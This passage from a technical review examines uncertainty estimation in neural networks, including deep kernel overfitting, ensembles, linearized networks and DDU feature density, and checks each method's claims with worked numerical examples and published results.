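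Andrew Wilson and colleagues, whose earlier work popularized deep kernel learning, reply that the fitted σ_f² is not a constant. It depends on the outcomes and on the kernel. Written out in full, the objective is

−(N/2) log[yᵀ(R + ηI)⁻¹y/N] − ½ log|R + ηI| + constant,

and its first part again measures how well the kernel explains the outcomes. They add that the original argument would apply to any kernel. If reducing the log determinant were all that mattered, an ordinary Gaussian process would always learn a huge lengthscale and fit something close to a straight line.

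We can check this with two observations. With η = 0.01, raising their correlation from 0 to 0.99 improves the log-determinant part by 1.62, whatever the outcomes are. The full objective rises by 2.30 if the outcomes are equal and falls by 2.30 if they are opposite. The data-fit term, as Ober and colleagues define it, stays at −1 throughout. The reply is therefore right that the kernel must still fit the data even when the data-fit term is constant.

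But a network can satisfy the restored term by overfitting. Suppose it learns its own prediction of each outcome, scales the predictions to a standard deviation of 0.1, and passes them on as the only feature. With a lengthscale of 1, two inputs whose predictions differ by one standard deviation have a correlation of 0.995, so nearly all inputs are highly correlated. The signal variance grows to compensate for the small feature. For 200 observations, with a residual variance one hundredth of the variance of the outcomes, the objective is roughly

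−100 × log(mean squared residual) − 15.

The penalty of 15 depends on the spread of the feature and the noise level, not on how jagged the prediction is across inputs. If the network halves its residuals by fitting noise, the objective gains 139 and the penalty grows by only about 3. An ordinary lengthscale can't do this, because lengthening it smooths the function everywhere. The reply therefore corrects the explanation for the overfitting but doesn't rule out the overfitting.

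It also contains no new experiments, so the empirical results of Ober and colleagues stand. On the UCI energy dataset, a deep kernel reached an objective of 3.01 per observation when each training step used all the data, and 1.21 when each step used a small batch. Across the UCI datasets, small batches generally led to less overfitting, even though they often reached a lower objective. Ober and colleagues credit the random noise in small-batch training, rather than the marginal likelihood, for the good results that others had obtained with deep kernels.

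They tested this explanation on images by increasing the batch size from 100 to 200 for face ages and from 100 to 500 for CIFAR-10. The table compares a frozen pretrained network with one that continues to train jointly with the Gaussian process. The objective is the per-observation lower bound on the log marginal likelihood.

| Task and network | Objective, small to large batch | Test log-likelihood, small to large batch |
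|---|---|---|
| Face ages, frozen | 1.05 to 0.75 | −7.55 to −5.36 |
| Face ages, joint | 1.03 to 1.43 | −4.74 to −10.43 |
| CIFAR-10, frozen | −0.02 to −0.02 | −1.14 to −1.07 |
| CIFAR-10, joint | 0.00 to 0.00 | −1.13 to −1.45 |

For face ages, joint training with larger batches improved the objective but worsened the test result. These averages come from three runs and have large standard errors, so the comparison with the frozen network is uncertain for this task. The CIFAR-10 results varied much less, and they show that joint training lost its advantage at the larger batch size and also with data augmentation.

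Andrew Wilson and colleagues accept that the marginal likelihood can conflict with good generalization. They recommend choosing the training procedure to suit the problem, and say that full-batch training often works well. They also suggest the conditional marginal likelihood as an alternative objective. It measures how well part of the data predicts the rest, and has improved deep kernels on small datasets. Ober (2022) goes further in *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models*, concluding that it is better to be as "fully Bayesian" as possible.

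Deep kernels remain useful, but the variance from a jointly trained one should be checked on held-out data before it is treated as a count of evidence. If training has made nearly all inputs correlated, each observation counts as evidence about nearly every input, however far away.

### Constraining the map

One group of remedies keeps a single map but limits what training can do to it. A map is bi-Lipschitz if there are positive constants L₁ and L₂ such that, for all inputs x and x′,

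L₁ × distance(x, x′) ≤ distance(z, z′) ≤ L₂ × distance(x, x′).

The lower bound stops different inputs from having identical features, and the upper bound stops similar inputs from having very different ones. SNGP and DUE aim for both bounds by using residual layers, each of which adds a correction to its input. If the corrections for any two inputs differ by at most c times the distance between the inputs, with c below 1, the layer multiplies that distance by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c. Spectral normalization can keep c small.

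The guarantee becomes loose over many layers. With c = 0.5 and ten layers, the network may multiply distances by anything from 0.001 to 58. The lower bound also cannot hold for all possible inputs if there are fewer features than input values, because no continuous map from 3,072 dimensions to 512 keeps all points distinct.

The constraint also doesn't remove the between-map term. In the earlier example, suppose map A keeps a and 0.1b, and map B keeps 0.1a and b. Both satisfy the lower bound with L₁ = 0.1. At the new input, each map gives a variance of 0.049 instead of 0.0099, but the between-map term is still 0.94. A single map gives a high variance only if it preserves both measurements at a similar scale. Ober and colleagues note that methods of this type still need tuning on a validation set.

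Other remedies add information from outside the training labels. *Latent Derivative Bayesian Last Layer Networks* (Watson, Lin and colleagues, 2021) attributes overconfidence on inputs away from the training data to features that overfit when trained with the marginal likelihood. It therefore places a prior on the derivatives of the model with respect to its inputs, which constrains the whole function instead of only the output weights.

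*Meta-Learning Adaptive Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes for Molecular Property Prediction* (Chen, Tripp and Hernández-Lobato, 2022) instead learns the feature map from many related tasks. For a new task, it fits only the kernel's own settings, such as its lengthscale and noise variance, so the new task's labels can't distort the map. However, the method needs suitable related tasks, and the map may lack features that mattered in none of them.

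### Averaging over maps

A fully Bayesian treatment samples many feature maps from the posterior over the network's weights. The average of their variances estimates the within-map term, and the variance of their predictions estimates the between-map term. Ober and colleagues did this on their 200 observations with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that uses the gradient over the whole dataset. This eliminated the overfitting and gave greater uncertainty outside the data than the ordinary Gaussian process did.

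For images they used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds noise to ordinary small-batch training so that the weights keep moving among plausible values. When predicting age from face images, the deep kernel's test log-likelihood rose from −4.74 for the best single-map version to 0.42, and its error fell to 0.16. A plain network sampled the same way reached a log-likelihood of 0.39, so most of the gain came from averaging over weights rather than from the Gaussian process.

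On CIFAR-10 the deep kernel's log-likelihood rose only from −1.13 to −1.11, but was still much better than the sampled plain network's −1.89. Ober and colleagues caution that this sampling method may be less accurate than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The sampling method also requires storing many networks and running each one at test time.

Ensembles replace posterior sampling with several separate training runs. If each run in the earlier example were equally likely to learn map A or map B, all members would learn the same map with probability 1/16 in an ensemble of five and 1/512 in an ensemble of ten. But if measurement a were easier to learn, every member might learn map A. Their agreement would then reflect the training method rather than the evidence in the data.

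How an ensemble combines its members also matters. Charpentier and colleagues propose an ensemble of NatPN models, NatPE, that adds up the members' evidence:

n_post = n_prior + n₁ + n₂ + … + n_M.

The prediction is the corresponding average, which gives more weight to members with more evidence. Charpentier and colleagues justify this as a series of Bayesian updates, one for each member. But successive updates should use separate observations. Here every member has trained on the same data, so five identical networks would give five times the evidence of one.

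Adding evidence across ensemble members also hides disagreement between them. Suppose there are two classes, and each of two members has 100 units of evidence, one entirely for class A and the other entirely for class B. NatPE gives a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 101 and 101, so the probability of class A has mean 0.5 and variance 0.0012. If we instead treat the two members as equally plausible alternatives, the law of total variance gives a variance of 0.24, almost 200 times as large. NatPE's result would indicate well-established label noise, although the two networks make opposite predictions with high confidence.

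NatPE nevertheless detects unfamiliar inputs better than a single NatPN. On the scale of the previous section, its evidence when trained on CIFAR-10 scored 83.2 on house numbers and 82.1 on faces, against 77.8 and 76.9 for a single NatPN. On Sensorless Drive it scored 83.7, above the single NatPN's 79.5 but below PostNet's 92.6. Summing evidence helps detection because the total is low only if every member assigns the input little evidence.

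The regression results give less support for treating the summed evidence as a count. On a robot-arm dataset, NatPE's calibration error was 5.49, compared with 2.04 for a single NatPN and 2.69 for an ordinary ensemble, although its prediction error was about the same as the single network's. The summed evidence may have made the model too confident, but Charpentier and colleagues did not test that explanation.

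### Linearizing the whole network

A cheaper approach trains one network and then considers small changes to all its weights. Let θ̂ be the trained weights and J(x) the gradient of the output with respect to them. For weights θ close to θ̂,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ̂) + J(x)ᵀ(θ − θ̂).

This is linear regression with J(x) as the feature vector, so the earlier variance formula applies. Its kernel, J(x)ᵀJ(x′), is the empirical neural tangent kernel. The gradient vector J(x) contains the last-layer features plus the gradients with respect to all earlier weights.

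Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026), in *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features*, argue that a Bayesian last layer underestimates uncertainty because it leaves out those earlier weights. Adding them enlarges the prior, and with the same noise this can never lower the posterior variance. The exact calculation is expensive for a large network and dataset, so they approximate the earlier-layer gradients as a linear function of the last-layer features, with a matrix A fitted by least squares. The variance becomes

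zᵀ(ZᵀZ/σ² + (I + AᵀA)⁻¹)⁻¹z.

The method differs from an ordinary Bayesian last layer only in the prior covariance of the output weights, which changes from I to I + AᵀA. It therefore takes about as much computation as an ordinary last-layer model, and computing the matrices from a random subset of the training data reduces this further. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues prove that their variance is never lower than the ordinary last-layer variance. They report better calibration in tests on regression, image classification and unfamiliar inputs.

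As with SNGP's kernel amplitude, a larger prior matters mainly where there is little data. The formula still uses only the new input's last-layer features, so two inputs with the same features get the same variance.

Joseph Wilson and colleagues dispute that the earlier layers are worth including. They compare the two kernels by the negative log marginal likelihood per observation as the amount of data and the width of the network grow in proportion. With suitable regularization, both kernels approach the best possible value when each layer has far more units than there are observations. When there are far more observations than units in each layer, only the full kernel can approach it. This second case is common in practice. For example, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has 2,048 last-layer features and 1.28 million training images.

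The theory assumes random weights and outcomes that are noise unrelated to the inputs. Its best possible value, about 1.42, is the entropy of that noise, so the theory cannot show which kernel captures what a trained network has learned. Joseph Wilson and colleagues therefore also tracked the marginal likelihood during training. In those experiments, the last-layer kernel ended with the better value even where it had started with the worse one.

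They then compared the two models on trained networks. The last-layer model had the better average log-likelihood on seven of nine UCI regression datasets, though many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Neither model was consistently better on image classifiers trained on FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, fine-tuned to classify film reviews, they measured how well the variance separated wrong answers from right ones.

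| Model for GPT-2 | Probability that a wrong answer has higher variance than a right one | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 0.842 ± 0.015 | 2.55 hours | 71 GB |
| Last layer only | 0.823 ± 0.025 | 0.26 hours | 21 GB |

These results are consistent with the theorem of Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues. Including more weights raises the variance, but a higher variance is not necessarily more accurate, and a uniform increase leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged. The setting also differs from that of Watson and colleagues, who studied features trained through the marginal likelihood. Joseph Wilson and colleagues train networks with an ordinary loss and add the Bayesian model afterwards. This setup resembles the frozen networks that performed well in the experiments of Ober and colleagues.

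The sampling method in the study also sets the observation noise to zero. With more observations than features, an exact last-layer posterior without noise has zero variance except in directions that the training features don't span. In practice the method stops training early, so directions that the data barely cover keep some of their variance too. The study therefore gives good evidence about rankings and overall performance but doesn't test whether last-layer variance falls at the right rate as data accumulate.

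Both models start from a single trained network, and the example with two measurements shows what they can miss as a result. Here, two networks have both learned map A. The shared network outputs w(ua + tb), with w = u = 1 and t = 0. The separate network outputs w₁u₁a + w₂u₂b, with w₁ = u₁ = 1 and w₂ = u₂ = 0. The table gives the variance at the new input, a = 1 and b = −1, with a prior variance of 1 for each weight.

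| Method | Shared network | Separate network |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Last layer with the enlarged prior | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| All weights | 2.67 | 0.010 |

In the shared network, a small change to t makes the output depend on b, so the full gradient shows the uncertainty. In the separate network, w₂ and u₂ are both zero, so a small change to either one alone has no effect. The linear approximation therefore misses map B, even though swapping the two pairs of weights would fit the training data equally well. Linearizing at one solution can detect alternatives within reach of small weight changes, but it can miss disagreement between separately trained maps.

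Joseph Wilson and colleagues suggest that a network's epistemic uncertainty comes from how it uses its features rather than from the features themselves, but their comparison can't establish this because both models keep the same trained solution. Deep ensembles performed best on the image tasks that included them. This would be expected if disagreement between feature maps matters, but ensembles also tend to predict better, which could explain part of their lead.

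## Experiments that compare feature density with Bayesian estimates

Exact posterior variance can't be computed for most trained networks, so experiments test feature density against measures that are easier to obtain, such as disagreement within an ensemble, success at detecting unfamiliar data, or the network's actual errors. Because these measures are substitutes for the posterior, a good result does not necessarily show that feature density tracks posterior variance.

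### Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

The class-by-class Gaussian density from the first section is part of a method that Mukhoti and colleagues call Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), which treats low density as epistemic uncertainty. For aleatoric uncertainty it uses the class probabilities from the network's ordinary output layer, the softmax, and computes their entropy:

H = −Σ p_c log p_c.

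The entropy is 0 if one class has probability 1, and 0.69 if two classes are equally likely. DDU classifies an input with high density and high entropy as ambiguous. If the density is low, DDU does not use the entropy, because networks trained on the same data can produce very different entropies for the same unfamiliar input.

The fitted Gaussians also give class probabilities, so one model could supply both kinds of uncertainty, as in earlier work by Postels and colleagues (2020). Mukhoti and colleagues show that a single mixture generally can't both fit the feature density best and predict the labels best. On CIFAR-10, the Gaussians were about as accurate as the softmax layer, but their calibration error was 4.1%, compared with 2.2% for the softmax layer.

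DDU also needs a suitable feature map, so it uses residual layers and spectral normalization, like SNGP. Mukhoti and colleagues tested the effect of the feature map on Dirty-MNIST, which mixes ordinary handwritten digits with an equal number of artificially ambiguous ones. The probability that a picture of clothing had lower feature density than a digit was 0.71 for LeNet, a small early network, 0.89 for VGG-16, a larger one without residual layers, and 0.999 for a ResNet-18 with both residual layers and spectral normalization.

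They suggest setting the density threshold from the training data, but such a threshold can flag far more new inputs than intended, as the previous section showed.

### Mutual information in an ensemble

To check whether density behaves like a Bayesian measure, Mukhoti and colleagues compare it with the mutual information between the label and the model. In an ensemble this is

I = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the members' predictions.

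Suppose there are two classes. If every member gives both classes probability 0.5, the two terms are equal and I is 0. If half the members give the first class probability 0.99 and the other half give it 0.01, the average is again 0.5, with entropy 0.69. But each member's entropy is only 0.056, so I is 0.64.

If the members were draws from the exact posterior, I would estimate the Bayesian mutual information. For two classes and small disagreements, that quantity is about

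Var(p) / (2p(1 − p)),

where p in the denominator is the mean probability. Dividing by p(1 − p) cancels the same factor in the Dirichlet variance. With C classes and a large total count, the mutual information of a Dirichlet posterior is therefore about (C − 1)/(2 × total count), whatever the mix of labels.

Mutual information is therefore easier for density to approximate than the variance of a class probability. In the first section's example, the density was the same for 200 observations of one class as for an even split, but the variance was about fifty times smaller for the single class. The mutual information differs much less, at 0.0021 for the single class and 0.0025 for the even split.

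### Growing training sets

The most direct comparison in the DDU paper uses training sets of increasing size. Mukhoti and colleagues trained a constrained ResNet-18 and an ensemble of five networks on each subset, then averaged each measure over the test images.

| Training data | Mean log density | Mean mutual information | Mean softmax entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of Dirty-MNIST | −2.7 × 10¹⁴ | 0.048 | 0.74 |
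| 2% of Dirty-MNIST | −7.9 × 10¹³ | 0.045 | 0.66 |
| 10% of Dirty-MNIST | −1,279 | 0.029 | 0.83 |
| 10% of CIFAR-10 | −1,715 | 0.457 | 0.32 |
| 20% of CIFAR-10 | −1,290 | 0.225 | 0.23 |
| 100% of CIFAR-10 | −325 | 0.048 | 0.27 |

With more data, the density rose and the mutual information fell, while the softmax entropy had no steady trend. Mukhoti and colleagues report that negative log density and mutual information had a correlation of 0.81 on Dirty-MNIST and 0.96 on CIFAR-10.

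Each of those correlations comes from only three pairs of averages, and recalculating them from the averages in the table gives the same values. Almost any quantity that changes steadily with the size of the training set would correlate about as strongly with the mutual information. For example, the negative of the training-set size has a correlation of 0.999 with the mutual information on Dirty-MNIST and 0.88 on CIFAR-10, although it is the same for every test image.

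The experiment therefore supports the claim that, on average, both measures indicate less uncertainty when there is more data. It can't show that they rank individual images in the same order. Suppose that after training on a small dataset, images A and B have negative log densities of 10 and 12, and mutual information of 0.2 and 0.1. After training on a larger dataset, the negative log densities are 4 and 6, and the mutual information is 0.06 and 0.02. Both averages have fallen, but B is still the more uncertain image by density and A by mutual information.

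In the same table, ten times as much CIFAR-10 data reduced the mutual information by a factor of 9.5, close to what a plain count would predict. The mean log density rose by 1,391, equivalent to a density about 10⁶⁰⁴ times higher. Part of this rise may come from a change in the scale of the features, since each subset had its own network. With 512 features, shrinking every feature by a factor of 2.3 raises the log density by 425, as much as it differed between the 10% and 20% subsets.

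On Dirty-MNIST, the two huge values probably arise because there were too few images to estimate the covariance matrices. One per cent of the dataset is about 120 images per class, far fewer than the 512 features of a ResNet-18, so most directions of feature space have no spread within a class. Any deviation in those directions is then an enormous number of standard deviations. A log density of −2.7 × 10¹⁴ corresponds to a distance of about 23 million standard deviations. With 10% of the dataset, there are about 1,200 images per class, enough to estimate the full matrix, and the log density returns to an ordinary size. The smallest CIFAR-10 subset has about 500 images per class, which is close to the number of features.

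### Detection and active learning

Two other experiments in the DDU paper do depend on individual inputs. In active learning, a model chooses which unlabelled examples a person labels next. Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 labelled digits and added the five with the lowest density in each round. The network reached 90% accuracy with 160 labels. An ensemble of three networks needed 155 using mutual information, and a single network needed 245 using softmax entropy.

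The advantage was clearer when the unlabelled pool held sixty ambiguous digits for every ordinary one. DDU reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels, while the network that chose by entropy peaked at 50% because it kept selecting digits that would stay ambiguous whatever it learned. The experiment shows that low density was a useful criterion for choosing which digits to label, but it tests only the lowest-density end of the ranking.

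DDU became well known in 2021 for its detection results. The table gives the probability that each score ranks an unfamiliar image as more uncertain than a familiar one. ImageNet-O contains photographs outside ImageNet's classes.

| Familiar and unfamiliar images | DDU density | Ensemble mutual information | Softmax entropy, one network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 0.979 | 0.972 | 0.944 |
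| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.913 | 0.913 | 0.894 |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 0.875 | 0.770 | 0.774 |
| ImageNet, ImageNet-O | 0.594 | 0.555 | 0.507 |

Feature density matched or beat the ensemble in all four rows, using a fraction of the compute. With VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, it did slightly worse than the ensemble on house numbers, scoring 0.893 against 0.910.

Similar detection scores do not imply similar uncertainties. The score only compares familiar images with unfamiliar ones, so a perfect detector keeps its perfect score if we reverse its ranking within each group. The score also doesn't measure rate or scale.

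Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that the optimal detector of unfamiliar data is the input density of the unfamiliar data divided by that of the familiar data. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on testing between two distributions. The ratio doesn't depend on the labels or the loss and, unlike posterior variance, it doesn't shrink as the training set grows.

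If the unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over feature space, the best detector is the reciprocal of the density of the familiar inputs, so the test favours density by construction. An exact posterior variance could do worse because an input in a low-density region can still have support from the data. In the earlier straight-line example, an input that a density-based detector would flag immediately had the support of 27 observations.

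### How reliable is the ensemble?

A comparison with an ensemble is only as reliable as the ensemble's own uncertainty estimates. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) tested whether epistemic uncertainty falls as the training set grows and rises as the network gets more parameters, as they expected it should. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes and measured their mutual information on the test images.

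The ensemble's uncertainty fell with more data, as expected, once the training set exceeded about a thousand images, but it rose with more data below that size. With the smallest training sets, uncertainty was also nearly the same for correctly and incorrectly classified images.

Fellaji and Pennerath then varied the size of simpler networks with two hidden layers. They used both ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, which gets varied predictions from one network by switching off random units. On MNIST, the uncertainty fell with more data, but also as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, uncertainty was low for large networks with little data, the region that gives the paper its title. In that region, and also for small networks with a lot of data, using the uncertainty to detect house numbers worked worse than chance. They do not determine the cause.

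For exact Bayesian inference, if the data come from the assumed model, adding observations can't raise the mutual information on average over possible datasets. The rise in mutual information below a thousand images therefore suggests that the ensemble approximates a posterior poorly in that range, or that the assumed model is wrong. There is no such guarantee when the network is made larger, because changing the network also changes the prior over functions.

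DDU's smallest CIFAR-10 subset had 5,000 images, above the range where the ensemble was unreliable, and the Dirty-MNIST images DDU used resemble the dataset on which more data reduced uncertainty. The trend in the growing-subset experiment therefore still holds. But if density and an ensemble disagree about an input, the ensemble can't be used to determine which is wrong.

Mukhoti and colleagues compared DDU, which uses feature density, with an ensemble of three networks, which serves as a Bayesian approximation, on Two Moons, a toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points. DDU was uncertain everywhere except on the data, while the ensemble was uncertain only along the boundary between the classes. They regard DDU's behaviour as ideal and attribute the ensemble's to the simplicity of the problem, which leads all three networks to generalize in the same way.

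### Comparison with actual errors

Paplhám and colleagues avoid the ensemble by measuring error directly. They define regret as the expected loss of a model's prediction minus the expected loss of the best possible prediction. Under logarithmic loss, with true class probabilities p and predicted probabilities q, the regret is

Σ p_c log(p_c/q_c).

If 90% of people would call an image a cat and the model gives that class probability 0.55, the regret is 0.29, which excludes the disagreement among people. For an exact Bayesian predictor, the posterior average of this regret is the mutual information. Under squared error, the average is the posterior variance of the predicted mean. Regret is therefore an observable quantity that both Bayesian measures can be used to predict.

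Measuring regret requires the true class probabilities, which ordinary datasets don't provide. Paplhám and colleagues mainly used CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. For each method, they discarded the most uncertain images first and tracked the average regret of those that remained. In the table, 0 means the best possible order and 1 means a random order.

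| Method | Score using its epistemic estimate | Score using its aleatoric estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential network, no density | 0.153 | 0.152 |
| SNGP | 0.370 | 0.338 |
| DDU | 0.438 | 0.520 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.476 | 0.466 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.478 | 0.450 |

Density did slightly better than the ensemble's mutual information, but each method predicts the regret of its own network, so the gap is little evidence that density is the better score. It is fairer to compare the aleatoric and epistemic estimates within each method. For the ensemble, SNGP and Laplace, the aleatoric estimate predicted regret better. DDU was the only method in the table whose epistemic estimate was clearly better. Density does not always predict regret well, though, since NatPN's evidence, which is also based on density, scored 1.86, much worse than random.

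DDU's two estimates, density and entropy, also complemented each other. Paplhám and colleagues measured how close each method came to the best trade-offs between the share of images it answers, their total loss and their regret. A weighted sum of the two came 17% closer than either one alone or their plain sum. For the ensemble, the improvement was 2.6%. This supports using separate estimators for the two kinds of uncertainty.

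The study also found that methods that detected unfamiliar images well did not reliably do well on the regret test. Across fourteen methods, the rank correlation between the two was 0.18 when the unfamiliar images were from CIFAR-100 and 0.04 when they were from more distant collections. Chance variation doesn't explain these low values, because the regret rankings from different training runs had a correlation of 0.93. On a dataset of faces with repeated estimates of age, the correlations between regret and detection were higher, at 0.64 and 0.47.

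Active learning also turned out to be a different task from estimating regret. On datasets with repeated labels for every training image, Paplhám and colleagues used the true regret to choose the next images to label. This generally led to worse models than using standard scores such as entropy. A label is most useful where it improves predictions on many other inputs, which regret at a single input does not measure. DDU's success in choosing images to label is therefore weak evidence that its density tracks posterior variance.

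Regret is an imperfect reference too, because it is the error of one trained network, whereas posterior variance is an average squared error. If an error is Gaussian with variance v, its square is below v/4 about 38% of the time, so an input with high posterior variance can have low regret. If all inputs had the same variance, even the exact posterior variance would do no better than chance on this test. Regret also includes errors from poor optimization and from a model that can't represent the truth.

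Methods based on spread may miss the part of a model's error that comes from bias. Paplhám and colleagues describe a study in which Jiménez and colleagues (2026) retrained models on many datasets drawn from a known synthetic process. Methods that output a distribution over predictions captured only part of the variance between the retrained models and none of their bias.

An exact posterior accounts for bias, but only on average under its prior. The first section's cell with ten observations, prior variance 1 and noise variance 4 has a posterior variance of 0.286. This is the sum of 0.204, the variance of the estimate between datasets, and 0.082, the average squared bias from pulling the estimate towards the prior mean. If the true value lies three prior standard deviations from that mean, the squared bias is 0.73, but the posterior variance is still 0.286. The larger bias would not show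 up in a count or a density either.

### Density scores for language models

Wang, Moktar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in LLMs*, compared twelve uncertainty scores on answers from Llama-2-7b-chat, an older language model. Two of the scores came from density estimation: a Mahalanobis distance and a version with fewer dimensions and a more robust covariance. They used unfamiliar questions from ALCUNA, a dataset about invented entities, as their test of epistemic uncertainty.

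They measured how much rejecting the most uncertain answers improves the quality of the remaining ones. A value of 1 is ideal, 0 is no better than rejecting answers at random, and a negative value is worse than random. The results depended heavily on the grader. The first two graders in the table are automatic measures of similarity to a reference answer, and the next two are language models.

| Grader, unfamiliar questions | Mahalanobis distance | Robust density | Mean token entropy |
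|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | −0.24 | −0.12 | 0.73 |
| BERTScore | −0.18 | −0.16 | 0.63 |
| Gemma | 0.41 | −0.09 | −0.13 |
| Vicuna | 0.48 | 0.12 | −0.16 |
| People | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.71 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that density scores are among the best for unfamiliar questions. They base this mainly on Gemma's grades, which they chose because they seemed close to human ones. But under the human grades, mean token entropy was the best of the twelve scores, and Mahalanobis distance was near the bottom.

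Another difficulty is that the grading rule gave "I don't know" the highest quality grade on unfamiliar questions. A score that correctly indicated a lack of knowledge would cause that answer to be rejected and lose credit for it. The test therefore doesn't separate the model's ignorance about the question from its ability to admit that ignorance.

The results also do not firmly establish that Mahalanobis distance measures epistemic uncertainty in particular. Wang and colleagues use familiar questions to test measures of aleatoric uncertainty. Mahalanobis distance ranked second among the twelve scores on bAbIQA, one of the two familiar datasets, with Gemma as the grader. The same score would therefore count as a good measure of either kind of uncertainty, depending on the questions. It directly measures distance from the training features, and whether that distance reflects ignorance depends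 on the model and the task.

### A comparison input by input

None of these studies compares, for each input, a feature density with an exact posterior variance computed from the same features. Paplhám and colleagues come closest. They fitted an exact Bayesian linear model with 400 bump-shaped features to 50 observations from a one-dimensional regression problem in which they knew the true function, the noise and the density of the training inputs.

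They then took the 20% of inputs ranked highest by each of several scores. One score was ½ log(1 + v(x)/σ²(x)), which rises with the ratio of posterior variance to noise variance. Another was the detection score, which here ranks inputs by the reciprocal of the training density. The top 20% under these two scores shared at most about half their inputs. Some of the disagreement must come from the noise variance, which rises from 0.001 to about 4 across the range. The detection score also used the true density of the inputs, not one fitted to features.

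A fuller experiment would take little compute for the last layer of a regression network with a frozen feature map. A researcher could refit the density and the posterior on growing subsets of the data while keeping the same map, so all the densities would be in the same units. Comparing density with posterior variance on each held-out input would show whether they rank the inputs consistently, and the growing subsets would show whether they change at corresponding rates as data is added. Converting the density to a pseudo-count would also allow a test of whether their magnitudes agree.

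The results of such a comparison would depend heavily on the choice of test inputs. Suppose ten equally common classes have the same Gaussian covariance and lie far apart in 512 features, and a linear output layer is fitted by regression. The class means differ along only nine directions. In the other 503, class-by-class density and posterior variance measure deviations in the same way. The squared Mahalanobis distance from the class mean would therefore have a correlation of about 0.99 with the posterior variance over ordinary inputs.

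An input midway between two class centres would show the same reversal as the earlier two-cluster example. If the centres are 20 standard deviations apart, the input's squared distance from the nearest class mean is 100 higher than an ordinary input's. Among ordinary inputs, that squared distance has a standard deviation of 32, so the midway input's density is unusually low, yet its posterior variance is about 1 per cent below average. A test limited to familiar images would miss this reversal and show almost perfect agreement between density and posterior variance.

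The last-layer comparison would leave out uncertainty about the feature map. For a small network, long runs of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo over all the weights could estimate the full posterior variance. Comparing that variance with densities from several separately trained feature maps would show how often an input has high density under every map while the maps' predictions disagree.
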